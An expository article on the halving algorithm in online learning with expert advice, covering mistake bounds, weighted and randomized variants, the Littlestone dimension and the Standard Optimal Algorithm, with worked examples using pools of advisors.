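# The halving algorithm and mistake bounds when one advisor in a pool is perfect

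## Predicting with a pool of advisors

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner answers questions one at a time and finds out after each answer whether it was right. The learner has a pool of N advisors, each of which answers every question yes or no, and it uses their answers to choose its own. Most of the literature calls the advisors experts, but they need no expertise, and an advisor can be a person, a program, a trained model or a scientific hypothesis. In the simplest version, one advisor is never wrong, but the learner does not know which. The standard rule for this version is the halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the advisors that have not yet been wrong and makes at most log2 N mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers.

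### The game, round by round

In each round, the advisors answer a question, and the learner sees their answers before giving its own. The true outcome is then revealed, and the learner can mark each advisor right or wrong for that round. In *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, Blum gives the example of predicting each day whether it will rain. The experts make their predictions, the learner makes its own, and then the learner finds out whether it rained. Before predicting, the learner receives only the experts' yes/no answers and no weather measurements, so it can learn only which experts to trust.

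A mistake is a round in which the learner's own answer differs from the outcome. Schapire and Bradley (2006), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, illustrate the game with four experts who predict whether the S&P 500 share index will rise or fall. Their first two days run like this:

| Day | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Advisor 3 | Advisor 4 | Learner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | up | down | up | up | up |
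| 2 | down | up | up | down | down | up |

The learner makes its first mistake on day 2, when advisors 1 and 4 are also wrong. Advisor 2 is then the only advisor that has made no mistakes, but it makes some later. By the end of the example, the four advisors have made 37, 12, 62 and 51 mistakes, and the learner has made 17.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) uses the same order of events, except that the learner receives only feedback on whether its own answer was right. With two possible answers, this feedback is enough to determine the outcome, since if the learner said yes and was wrong, the outcome was no.

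The game needs no assumptions about probability, so the sequence of questions can be anything. Statistical theories of learning, by contrast, usually assume that the questions are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so that the past resembles the future. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, allows the sequence to be fixed, random, or chosen by an adversary who adapts to the learner, as senders of spam adapt to a filter. Schapire and Bradley point out that an adversary who knows a learner's deterministic rule can simulate it beforehand and write down a sequence on which it will go wrong, without watching the learner play.

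Blum assumes nothing about the quality or independence of the other N−1 advisors. They may be ignorant, they may be copies of one another, and they may collude against the learner with full knowledge of its rule. Suppose that 999 colluding advisors share a pool with one that is always right. They can outvote it, but if they all give the same wrong answer, the learner ignores them from then on. They can force more mistakes on a learner that uses the halving algorithm if only some of them answer wrongly each time, but never more than nine in total.

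### One advisor that is always right

An opponent with complete freedom could still make the learner wrong in every round. As Shalev-Shwartz notes, it could keep asking the same question, wait for the learner's answer and declare the opposite to be true. The outcomes therefore have to be restricted in a way that depends on the pool. The theory begins with the realizable setting, in which the learner may assume that the pool contains a perfect advisor, meaning one fixed advisor whose answer is right in every round. The opponent still picks the questions and the outcomes, but at least one advisor must agree with all of the outcomes. The opponent need not decide in advance which one. In Littlestone's argument for how many mistakes an opponent can force, the opponent contradicts the learner for as long as it can, then names the perfect advisor from among those it has not contradicted.

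This definition requires one fixed advisor to be right in every round. It is easy to confuse with the weaker condition that some advisor is right in each round, which gives no mistake bound. Suppose a pool has two advisors, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. In every round one of the two is right, whatever the outcome, so the weaker condition excludes no sequence of outcomes. An opponent can then wait for the learner's answer and declare the opposite. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while the better advisor has made at most T/2. Shalev-Shwartz credits this example to Cover.

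In practice, it is easy to confuse having some advisor who is right each time with having one advisor who is right every time. A hospital may truthfully say that on each hard case, at least one member of its panel made the right diagnosis. If it was a different member each time, and nobody could have predicted which, the panel's record doesn't help decide whom to follow on the next case. If there is a pattern, the learner can add an advisor that uses it, such as "follow the cardiologist on heart cases and the neurologist on the rest". If that composite is right every time, it is a perfect advisor, though including it makes the pool larger.

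The good advisor may also change now and then, a case between one advisor that is always right and a different one each round. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analyses a sequence split into s segments, each with a possibly different good advisor. It gives a rule that does not need to know where the segments begin or how many there are. The rule's mistakes are at most a constant times s·log N plus the mistakes that each segment's good advisor makes within its segment. Each change of good advisor therefore adds on the order of log N mistakes to the bound. If the good advisor changes every round, s equals the number of rounds and the bound is no longer informative, which agrees with the example of the two stubborn advisors.

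A perfect advisor must also make no mistakes in the future. A surviving advisor has made no mistakes so far, which is a weaker property, as advisor 2 in the stock-market table showed. In the realizable setting, the perfect advisor is always among the survivors, usually alongside others that have been right so far by luck or because the questions have been easy.

### Advisors as hypotheses

Much of this theory comes from papers that describe the same problem in terms of a learner instead of advisors. The learner tries to identify an unknown function, the target, which maps each question to yes or no. It is told only that the target belongs to some class of candidate functions, or hypotheses. Blum calls this learning a concept class.

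A hypothesis becomes an advisor if we use its value on each question as its answer. Littlestone and Warmuth do this, and they call such pools "pools of algorithms" and "pools of functions" interchangeably. The target becomes the perfect advisor, and N becomes the number of hypotheses in the class. Blum converts advisors into hypotheses by treating the list of their answers as the question. The i-th hypothesis is then the function that returns the i-th entry of the list. One of Littlestone's small examples has this form, with five-bit questions and five hypotheses that each report one of the bits.

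The translation works because a rule such as halving uses only the answers and the outcomes. The count of mistakes is the same whether a "yes" came from a formula, a neural network or a person with private information. An advisor may also learn from the outcomes and answer a repeated question differently, which a fixed function cannot do. The hypotheses that agree with every outcome so far are called the version space, a term Littlestone takes from Mitchell.

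The size of the pool does change in practice. A panel of people might have ten members, while a class of hypotheses can easily have 2^100. A ceiling of 100 mistakes is still useful for a class that large, but no computer can store the list. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) remarks that an explicit list of the remaining hypotheses is infeasible in most domains, though for some classes of logical formulas she finds a way to get the majority's answer without one.

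### A ceiling on the total, with no promise about timing

A mistake bound is an upper limit on the learner's total number of mistakes that holds for every sequence of outcomes the assumptions allow. For a rule A and a class of hypotheses C, Littlestone defines M_A(C) as the largest number of mistakes A makes over all sequences of questions and all possible targets in C. Any number at least that large is a mistake bound for A on C.

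A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes, however many rounds there are. With a pool of 1,024 advisors, one of them perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes. A forecaster that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 10 mistakes in a thousand rounds and about 10,000 in a million. Over a million rounds, the halving algorithm's error rate is at most 0.001%, although it can be wrong in all of the first ten.

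Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, measure a forecaster by the loss it accumulates over many rounds because risk, the expected loss on a fresh question, is undefined without a probabilistic model. The usual alternative is Valiant's "probably approximately correct" model, in which examples come at random from a fixed distribution. The learner must, with high probability, find a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of further examples from that distribution. Littlestone describes ways to convert any learner with a mistake bound into one that meets Valiant's standard, so the worst-case guarantee remains useful when examples are random.

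Without assumptions about probability, nobody can say when the mistakes will come. Littlestone points out that an opponent can repeat one familiar question for as long as it likes and then switch to questions for which the learner is unprepared. Suppose that two advisors survive and that they agree for a thousand rounds. The learner makes no mistakes in that time, but it also learns nothing about which of the two is perfect. In round 1,001 they disagree, and the learner may choose wrongly. A long run of correct answers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the learner will make no more mistakes. The learner can be sure of that only when a single advisor survives, or when it knows that the survivors will never disagree again.

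### Where the ideas came from

The first version of the result appeared more than a decade before the current vocabulary, in a Russian note by Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), *On the prediction of general recursive functions*. It studied a learner that sees successive values of an unknown computable function from a known infinite list and must predict each next value. Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks restate the theorem in English, with its proof, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*. Each function on the list gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The learner predicts the value with the greatest total weight among the functions that fit the data so far. If the true function has weight p, the learner makes at most log2(1/p) errors. If the weights shrink slowly down the list, this bound is log2 n plus much smaller terms for the n-th function. The main term is about 20 for the millionth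 function. Later authors made the special case of a finite pool with equal weights famous.

Angluin arrived at that special case by studying a learner that proposes a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is correct, which she calls an equivalence query. If the answer is no, the learner receives a counterexample. In her illustration, the unknown concept is which of two poker hands wins, and a counterexample is a pair of hands for which the proposed rule is wrong. Trying N hypotheses one by one can take N−1 queries. Angluin showed that proposing the majority vote of the remaining hypotheses takes only about log2 N queries, and she described this as a special case of the 1972 result.

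Littlestone's paper in *Machine Learning* gave the subject most of its present form. He set out the sequence of trials, defined the optimal mistake bound of a class and named the halving algorithm, crediting the idea to Barzdin and Freivald, to Mitchell and to Angluin. He also proved that a learner that makes at most M mistakes can identify the target with at most M+1 of Angluin's queries, and that a learner that needs Q queries can be made into one that makes at most Q mistakes. Maass and Turán, who worked on the query version, attribute the basic model jointly to Barzdin and Freivalds, Angluin and Littlestone.

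Littlestone and Warmuth then shifted the emphasis from hypotheses to advisors in a 1989 conference paper, which was published in a journal in 1994. Their pool consists of arbitrary prediction algorithms, whose answers are combined by a "master algorithm". They also addressed the main weakness of halving, which is that it removes the whole pool if every advisor eventually errs. Their weighted majority algorithm multiplies an advisor's weight by a fixed factor below one each time it errs, so one error no longer disqualifies it. Halving is the extreme case in which the factor is zero.

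### Choosing a rule

The halving algorithm is a good rule for a learner that sees every outcome and can rely on a perfect advisor. Most people who consult a pool of advisors are in a harder position. Their best advisor may sometimes err, in which case the sensible aim is low regret, meaning few mistakes beyond those of the best advisor. They may also not see the outcomes. A doctor who refers patients elsewhere and never learns what happened to them cannot tell which of her advisors to drop. A mistake bound also counts a wrong rain forecast and a fatal dose as one mistake each, so it is of little use to someone who cannot survive the first mistake. Which rule to follow depends on how often the best advisor errs, how often the learner sees the outcomes, and how much harm a single mistake can do.

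## Running the halving algorithm

To run the halving algorithm, a learner keeps a list of the advisors that have made no mistakes so far. At the start, all N advisors are on it. Every round then has four steps:

1. Collect the answers of the surviving advisors.
2. Give the answer that most of them gave. If the vote is a tie, give either answer.
3. See the outcome.
4. Strike every survivor that answered wrongly off the list, even if the learner's own answer was right.

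As the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes it, the algorithm counts each advisor's vote fully until the advisor's first mistake, and never again after that. The remaining advisors have equal votes because they all have perfect records. Littlestone allows either answer in a tie, but his formal version always answers 0. The examples below do the same, with "no" for 0.

### Why it makes at most log2 N mistakes

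When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the survivors gave the same wrong answer. Step 4 removes all of them, so each mistake cuts the list to half its length or less. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M advisors remain. The perfect advisor never answers wrongly, so it is always one of them. Therefore

1 ≤ N/2^M, which is the same as M ≤ log2 N.

Since M is a whole number, we can round log2 N down. For 1,000 advisors, log2 N is 9.97, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes.

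The lecture notes *Learning from Experts* present this proof as an example of a potential argument. Such an argument needs a quantity that starts at a known value, cannot fall below a known floor, and shrinks by at least a fixed amount or factor with each mistake. Here the quantity is the number of survivors, which starts at N and cannot fall below 1. The notes later analyse weighted voting using the advisors' total weight instead of the number of survivors.

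Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, notes that the proof also covers an opponent that sets the outcome after seeing the learner's choice. The proof does require a perfect advisor. If the list becomes empty, the pool had no perfect advisor and the bound does not apply.

The proof also doesn't use the rounds in which the learner is right. Step 4 may remove advisors in those rounds too, but we can't know in advance how many. Littlestone observes that the same bound holds for a learner that updates its list only after its own mistakes. Blum (2020), in *An Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning*, calls such a learner conservative. He shows how to make any learner conservative without raising its mistake bound, by restoring its state from before each round that it gets right.

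### Following a single survivor

A simpler rule is to pick any one survivor and follow it until it errs, then pick another. Each mistake removes at least the advisor that the learner was following, and the perfect advisor always stays, so this rule makes at most N−1 mistakes. Schapire and Bradley prove this bound just before the halving bound. *Weighted Majority, Mistake Bound Model, and Winnow Algorithm* (Gupta and Kuppili, 2007) describes the worst case, a sequence in which only the advisor that the learner is following errs each time. With 1,024 advisors, the learner could then make 1,023 mistakes, while the halving algorithm would make at most ten, because each of its mistakes removes at least half of the remaining advisors.

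Picking the survivor at random gives a much better guarantee. Littlestone and Warmuth show that a learner that follows a randomly drawn survivor, and draws again whenever that one errs, makes at most ln N mistakes on average. For 1,024 advisors that is about 6.9, below the halving algorithm's bound of ten. However, the average is over the learner's own random draws, so an unlucky learner can do worse. The guarantee also assumes that the outcomes and the advisors' answers do not depend on those draws. An opponent that sees each draw before choosing the outcome can still force N−1 mistakes.

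### Two sequences with eight advisors

The halving algorithm can make from zero to log2 N mistakes, depending on which advisors err in each round. Two short sequences with eight advisors illustrate this. In both, advisor 8 is the perfect one.

In the even-split sequence, the survivors divide equally in every round, and the outcome always goes against the learner:

| Round | Survivors answering no | Survivors answering yes | Learner | Outcome | Survivors left |
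|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | no | yes | 4 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | no | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | no | yes | 1 |

The learner makes three mistakes, which is exactly log2 8. Over the three rounds, each of the eight advisors gives a different one of the eight possible patterns of answers, from no-no-no for advisor 1 to yes-yes-yes for advisor 8, so exactly one advisor matches the outcomes, whatever they are. A learner that breaks ties differently does no better, because the opponent can still declare the opposite of each prediction, and a different advisor is then perfect.

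In the single-dissenter sequence, one survivor is wrong in each round and all the others are right. Advisor 1 errs in round 1, advisor 2 in round 2, and so on up to advisor 7:

| Round | Advisor that errs | Votes, right to wrong | Learner | Survivors left | Most mistakes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 to 1 | right | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 to 1 | right | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 to 1 | right | 5 | 2 |
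| 4 | 4 | 4 to 1 | right | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 to 1 | right | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 to 1 | right | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 to 1 | right or wrong | 1 | 0 |

The learner removes seven advisors and makes at most one mistake, at the tie in round 7. A learner that always follows the lowest-numbered survivor makes seven mistakes on the same sequence, because in each round it follows the advisor that errs. A learner that follows a randomly chosen survivor in each round makes about 1.7 mistakes on average (1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2), and 1.5 on the even-split sequence.

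A conservative learner, which updates its list only after its own mistakes, may do even better on the single-dissenter sequence. Suppose that each of the first seven advisors errs only once. The vote among all eight advisors is then 7 to 1 in every round, so the conservative learner makes no mistakes and never removes anyone. The ordinary halving algorithm reaches a tie in round 7 only because it has already removed six advisors that would have answered correctly. But it eventually identifies the perfect advisor, while the conservative learner still has all eight on its list.

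### Several perfect advisors and unequal votes

If the pool contains m perfect advisors instead of one, the list always contains at least m advisors. Therefore m ≤ N/2^M, so the learner makes at most log2(N/m) mistakes, as Littlestone and Warmuth note. With eight advisors, two of them perfect, the bound falls from three mistakes to two. If more than half of the advisors are perfect, the majority is always right and the learner makes no mistakes. The learner does not need to know m to benefit, because it follows the same steps whatever m is.

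If the learner trusts some advisors more than others from the start, it can give them unequal shares of the vote that add up to 1, as in the 1972 rule of Barzdiņš and Freivald. Their bound is log2(1/w) mistakes, where w is the perfect advisor's share, and it follows in the same way as log2 N. Each mistake removes at least half of the total share held by advisors still on the list, and w always remains, so w ≤ 1/2^M after M mistakes. Equal shares of 1/N give log2 N again. If there are several perfect advisors, w is their combined share.

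This bound holds even if the shares are inaccurate. A learner that gives the perfect advisor a share of 1/1,000 makes at most nine mistakes, and one that gives it half of the vote makes at most one. When the advisors are formulas or programs, Blum gives each one a share of 1/2^s, where s is the length of its description in bits, in a code in which no description is the beginning of another. The learner then makes at most one mistake per bit of the perfect advisor's description, so it makes few mistakes if a simple advisor is perfect.

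Blum adds that if the perfect advisor is drawn at random with probabilities equal to the shares, the expected number of mistakes is at most the entropy of the shares, which is the average of log2(1/w) weighted by the shares. For four advisors with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75, slightly below the log2 4 = 2 for equal shares.

Littlestone and Warmuth approach unequal votes from the other direction. Suppose the learner wants to make at most M_i mistakes if advisor i is the perfect one, and sets such a target for every advisor. It can meet all of the targets at once if the numbers 1/2^(M_i) add up to less than 2, by using them as the starting weights. (They also prove that no deterministic rule can meet targets outside this limit when the advisors may answer in any combination.)

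With eight advisors, the learner can choose one favourite with a target of zero mistakes and keep a target of three for each of the others, since 1 + 7/8 is less than 2. The favourite then outvotes the other seven combined. If it is perfect, the learner makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the learner makes one mistake by following it and at most two more among the remaining seven advisors, so the worst case is still three mistakes, as with equal votes. Adding a second favourite with a target of one mistake requires raising the targets for the other six advisors to four.

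### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, such as which of five horses will win, the learner gives the answer with the most votes, even if fewer than half of the survivors gave it. Devanur (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, defines the majority this way and proves the same log2 N bound.

A mistake still removes at least half of the list, even if the winning answer had only 40% of the votes, because the learner removes everyone who gave any wrong answer. The correct answer had no more votes than the winning one, so at most half of the advisors gave it, and only they stay on the list. If ten remaining advisors split 4–3–3 and one of the answers with three votes is correct, the learner removes seven of them.

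This argument requires the learner to see the correct answer. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, give the example of an advertiser who chooses an advert and learns only whether the viewer clicked on it. If the viewer doesn't click, the advertiser can rule out only the advisors who recommended that advert. With r adverts to choose from, these may be only 1/r of the remaining advisors, and the mistake bound rises to the order of r·log N.

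### What it costs to enlarge the pool

Doubling the pool adds one mistake to the bound, since log2(2N) = log2 N + 1. The learner can therefore include many candidates, in the hope that one is perfect, without raising the bound much. Going from a thousand advisors to a million raises it from 9 mistakes to 19.

The quality of the new advisors does not affect this calculation. Even copies of a bad advisor increase N, although they add no new opinions. But if the learner copies every advisor equally often, including the perfect one, N and m grow by the same factor and log2(N/m) stays the same.

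Copies of bad advisors can increase the number of mistakes the learner makes, as well as the mistake bound. Take a pool of five advisors, A to E, where E is perfect and A, B, C and D err one after another, as in the single-dissenter sequence. With one vote each, the right answer wins 4 to 1, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the learner can go wrong only at the final tie. Now suppose the pool contains eight copies of A, four of B, two of C, and one each of D and E, for 16 entries in total. In round 1, the eight copies of A tie with the other eight entries. In round 2, the four copies of B tie with the remaining four, and rounds 3 and 4 are also ties. If every tie goes the wrong way, the learner makes four mistakes, which is log2 16.

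A learner that knows which entries are copies can avoid this by counting each advisor once. A learner cannot recognise copies from their answers alone, because two advisors that have always agreed may still disagree on the next question.

Because the mistake bound grows with the pool, the learner also can't get a useful guarantee by creating its own perfect advisor. For a fixed number of rounds T, it could add an imaginary advisor for every possible sequence of yes/no outcomes, and one of them would be right every time. As *Learning from Experts* points out, this takes 2^T advisors, so the bound becomes T, which even a learner that is wrong in every round satisfies. The even-split pool is this construction for T = 3. A large pool is useful only if the number of rounds is well above log2 N.

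### What the bound leaves out

The two eight-advisor sequences show that the bound doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. The learner makes all of its mistakes in the first three rounds of the even-split sequence, and its only possible mistake in the last round of the single-dissenter sequence.

The learner can still work out how many mistakes remain possible. If S advisors survive, the proof applies to them as a new pool, so the learner will make at most log2 S more mistakes. The last column of the single-dissenter table gives this number, rounded down. It falls even in rounds that the learner gets right. But it's only an upper limit, so the learner may already have made its last mistake when the limit is still above zero. If the learner knows that the pool has m perfect advisors, it can be sure it will make no more mistakes once fewer than 2m survive, because the perfect ones then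 form a majority.

The bound also doesn't measure the computation needed to consult the advisors. Littlestone and Warmuth note that the learner has to run every advisor in the pool, while the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. Making the pool a thousand times larger adds about ten mistakes to the bound but requires about a thousand times as much computation. The standard methods also track every advisor's record, which *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) points out takes memory at least proportional to N. The halving algorithm needs only one bit per advisor, to record whether it survives. Even that is too much for the largest classes of hypotheses, which is why *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) calls the algorithm computationally inefficient.

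One way to reduce the work is to consult only part of the pool at first. Littlestone and Warmuth do this for an infinite numbered list of advisors, giving less weight to votes further down the list. Their learner starts with the first few advisors and brings in more after each mistake. How many it needs depends on how quickly the weights shrink. If advisor i has a weight of 1/2^i, the learner consults only 19 advisors after ten mistakes, but it may make about a million mistakes if the millionth advisor is the perfect one. If the weight is 1/(i(i+1)), the learner makes at most about 40 mistakes in that case, but it must consult about 270,000 advisors after ten mistakes.

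General shortcuts give only limited help. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) consider a black box that returns the advisor with the best record so far in a single step. They study the harder problem in which the best advisor may err, and the learner wants its average regret per round to shrink towards zero. The box reduces the computing time this takes from order N to order √N, or from about a million steps to about a thousand for a million advisors. They prove that no method using the box can do much better. If the examples were random draws from a fixed distribution, the same box would reduce the time to order log N. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) reviews this and later work, and concludes that such boxes do not by themselves remove the computational burden of learning against an adversary.

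Using less memory also weakens the regret guarantee. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) describes a method whose memory grows only with a power of log N, but whose regret over T rounds is of order √(NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. That bound is useful only when there are more rounds than advisors. Devanur shows that a randomized weighted vote that tracks every advisor has regret of at most 2√(T·log N).

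The learner can do much better if the advisors have a structure it can use. Gupta and Kuppili consider a spam filter in which each advisor is a set of suspicious words and calls an email spam if it contains any of them. With 100 possible words there are 2^100 such advisors, too many to list. Instead, the learner can start with a list of all 100 words and call an email spam if it contains any word on the list. Whenever the learner wrongly calls an email spam, it removes every word in that email from the list.

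The perfect advisor's words never appear in a legitimate email, so they stay on the list, and the learner never misses spam. Each false alarm removes at least one word. The learner therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, the same bound as the halving algorithm, and it needs to store only 100 words.

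## The fewest mistakes any rule can guarantee

In the spam example, the halving algorithm and the list of 100 words have the same mistake bound, 100. No deterministic rule, meaning one that uses no randomness, can have a lower bound. *The Mistake-Bound Model*, a set of lecture slides based on Blum's notes, gives the proof. Suppose the learner receives 100 emails, each containing a single suspicious word that appears in none of the others. After each of the learner's answers, the opponent declares the opposite to be true, so the learner makes 100 mistakes. The pool still has a perfect advisor, the one whose set contains exactly the words from the emails declared spam.

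### Forcing log2 N mistakes

The opponent's strategy in the even-split sequence with eight advisors works with any pool whose advisors can answer in every combination. Let d be log2 N rounded down, so that 2^d is at most N. The opponent assigns each of the 2^d possible strings of d yes/no answers to a different advisor, which gives one answer from its string per round. In every round, the opponent declares the opposite of the learner's answer correct.

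After d rounds, the learner has made d mistakes. One advisor's string matches all d outcomes, and the opponent makes that advisor the perfect one by letting it be right in all later rounds.

With 1,000 advisors, the opponent uses 512 of them and forces nine mistakes. The halving algorithm never makes more than nine, so no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer unless the learner knows something about how the advisors will answer.

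### Two pools of 1,024 advisors

A learner that does know how its advisors answer may make far fewer mistakes. Suppose that a machine has 1,024 parts, that exactly one is faulty, and that each advisor blames a different part. The questions have the form "is part x faulty?", and only the advisor that blames part x answers yes. The learner can answer no until it makes a mistake. That mistake means the correct answer was yes, which identifies the faulty part and leaves one surviving advisor. The learner therefore makes at most one mistake, although log2 N is 10. Littlestone uses a pool of this kind to show that log2 N can be far too high a bound, and notes that the halving algorithm also makes at most one mistake on it.

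Suppose the questions are whether a type of rope will hold x kilograms, for x from 1 to 1,023. Advisor j believes the rope breaks at j kilograms, so it answers yes for every weight below j. The opponent first asks about 512 kilograms. Advisors 1 to 512 answer no and the other 512 answer yes. Whatever the learner answers, the opponent declares the opposite correct, then asks about the middle of the range on which the surviving advisors disagree. The learner has made ten mistakes by the time only one advisor is left.

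The rope advisors can't answer in every combination, because none of them thinks that the rope will hold 700 kilograms but not 300. For any two weights, they give at most three of the four possible pairs of answers. Statisticians describe this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of questions on which a pool can give every pattern of answers. It is 1 for both the rope pool and the faulty-part pool. Littlestone proves that no deterministic rule can have a mistake bound below this dimension, but the lowest possible bound can be far above it, as in the rope pool, where the opponent forces ten mistakes by choosing each question based on the previous outcomes.

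### Trees of questions

We can draw the opponent's plan as a tree. Each node holds a question, and its two branches, one for the outcome no and one for yes, lead to the question the opponent would ask next. A pool shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some advisor in the pool agrees with all the outcomes along it. The Littlestone dimension of a pool is the depth of the deepest tree it shatters, counting only trees in which all paths are equally long. A pool of one advisor has dimension 0.

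If a pool shatters a tree of depth d, an opponent can force d mistakes. It asks the question at the top, declares the opposite of the learner's answer, follows the branch for that outcome and repeats. Whichever path the opponent takes, at least one advisor agrees with all d outcomes because the pool shatters the tree.

The rope pool shatters a tree of depth 10, with 512 kilograms at the top and 256 and 768 on the next level. The faulty-part pool doesn't shatter any tree of depth 2. If the first outcome is yes, only one advisor survives, and one advisor can't agree with both outcomes of a second question.

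A tree of depth d has 2^d paths, and each needs a different advisor, so the Littlestone dimension is at most log2 N. It can be small even when N is infinite. If the machine had infinitely many parts, the learner would still make at most one mistake. But if the rope could break at any fraction of a kilogram, the opponent could divide the range forever, and no rule would have a mistake bound.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

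Littlestone also found a rule, which he called the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that never makes more mistakes than the dimension. It keeps the same list of survivors as the halving algorithm. For each question, it splits the survivors by their answer, yes or no, and gives the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. If that answer is wrong, it removes the group that could have led to more future mistakes, which is not always the larger group.

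Suppose the survivors have dimension d. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because each would then shatter a tree of depth d, and joining the two trees under the current question would make a tree of depth d+1 that the survivors shatter. At least one group therefore has dimension d−1 or less. A mistake leaves the learner with the group of lower dimension, so each mistake reduces the dimension by at least one. The dimension can't fall below 0 because the perfect advisor always survives. The learner therefore makes at most d mistakes, which is also the number an opponent can force.

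The halving algorithm does not always achieve this minimum. Littlestone's example has nine advisors and eight questions. Advisors 1 to 5 each answer yes to only one question, a different one of the first five. Advisors 6 to 9 all answer no to the first five questions and yes to question 6, and each gives a different combination of answers to questions 7 and 8.

Suppose the opponent starts with question 6. The vote is five to four for no, so the halving algorithm answers no. If the outcome is yes, advisors 6 to 9 remain, and questions 7 and 8 split them evenly, so the opponent can force two more mistakes. The Standard Optimal Algorithm answers yes, because the four advisors who say yes have dimension 2 and the five who say no have dimension 1. If it is wrong, it makes at most one more mistake. Littlestone also checks the other seven questions and finds that this rule never makes more than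 two mistakes in total, while halving can make three.

The gap can be much wider than one mistake. Take a machine with ten modules that contain 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 part. One advisor correctly believes that nothing is faulty, and each of the other 1,023 blames a different part. A module passes its test unless it contains a faulty part, and the opponent can ask whether a module will pass or whether a part is faulty.

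When the opponent asks about the largest module, 512 of the 1,024 advisors predict that it will fail. The halving algorithm, which answers no in a tie, also predicts a failure and is wrong. The next module splits the remaining 512 advisors evenly, and the pattern continues for ten mistakes in all. A few extra parts in each module would turn the ties into clear majorities. A learner that predicts that every module will pass and every part is sound makes at most two mistakes on this pool, one to find the faulty module and one to find the faulty part.

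The Standard Optimal Algorithm takes more computation than the halving algorithm, which only counts votes. To find the dimension of a group, the learner has to consider how every further question would split it, then how every question after that would split the results, and so on.

### Following a random survivor

These opponents all rely on knowing what the learner will answer. A learner can prevent this by choosing its answers partly at random. We usually assume that the opponent knows the learner's rule, and therefore the probability of each answer, but sets the outcome without knowing the result of the draw. The goal is then to keep the expected number of mistakes low. This number is the sum of the learner's probabilities of being wrong in each round.

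The simplest random rule follows a survivor drawn with equal probability. It should make a fresh draw every round, because an opponent that watches the learner's past answers may be able to work out which advisor it has been following. If S advisors survive and r of them answer wrongly, the chance of a mistake is r/S. This is at most

1/S + 1/(S−1) + … + 1/(S−r+1),

since the sum has r terms and none is below 1/S. The next round starts with S−r survivors, so its sum begins where this one stopped. Over the whole game, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1/N + 1/(N−1) + … + 1/2, which is below ln N. The learner reaches this sum, about 1.72 for eight advisors, in the single-dissenter sequence.

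*Close to the Perfect Expert, now Without Outcomes* (Koolen, 2015) extends the bound to a learner that gives some advisors larger initial shares than others. If the learner follows a surviving advisor drawn with probability proportional to its initial share, and the perfect advisor's share is w, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln(1/w). When the advisors that err hold a fraction q of the surviving shares, the learner errs with probability q, and removing those advisors lowers the logarithm of the surviving total by −ln(1−q), which is at least q. The total starts at 1 and never falls below w, so the logarithm falls by at most ln(1/w) altogether.

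No other way of choosing an advisor to copy has a better worst case than equal probabilities. Suppose the learner assigns a probability to each advisor before the votes come in, then copies whichever advisor it draws. The opponent can make the survivor with the highest probability err and let the other survivors be right. With S survivors, the learner then errs with probability at least 1/S, even if it gives some probability to struck-off advisors, because the opponent can make them err too. If the opponent repeats this until one advisor is left, the learner makes at least 1/N + … + 1/2 mistakes on average, the same sum as before. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) calls rules of this kind proper and reports that they are suboptimal even when the pool has a perfect advisor.

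### Looking at the vote first

The learner can do better by seeing how the survivors vote before it settles on the probabilities. Brânzei and Peres (2018), in *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert*, describe such a rule, which they take from an earlier textbook. If a fraction x of the survivors is in the majority, the learner follows the majority with probability 1 + ½ log2 x. With eight survivors, the chances of following the majority under the three rules are as follows:

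| Vote | Majority rule | Random survivor | Vote-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–4 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 5–3 | 100% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| 6–2 | 100% | 75% | 79.2% |
| 7–1 | 100% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| 8–0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the vote is 7 to 1, the new rule follows the dissenter 9.6% of the time. A learner that copies a randomly sampled advisor can't match this rate for every possible dissenter, because it would have to choose each of the eight advisors with probability 9.6%, and those probabilities add up to only 77% instead of the required 100%.

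The vote-based rule makes at most ½ log2 N mistakes on average. The proof compares the chance of a mistake in each round with the fall in ½ log2 S, where S is the number of survivors:

- If the majority is right, the chance of a mistake is −½ log2 x. The number of survivors falls from S to xS, so ½ log2 S falls by exactly the same amount.
- If the majority is wrong, the chance of a mistake is 1 + ½ log2 x. The number of survivors falls to (1−x)S, so ½ log2 S falls by −½ log2(1−x). The fall is at least as large as the chance of a mistake whenever x(1−x) ≤ ¼, which is true for every x.

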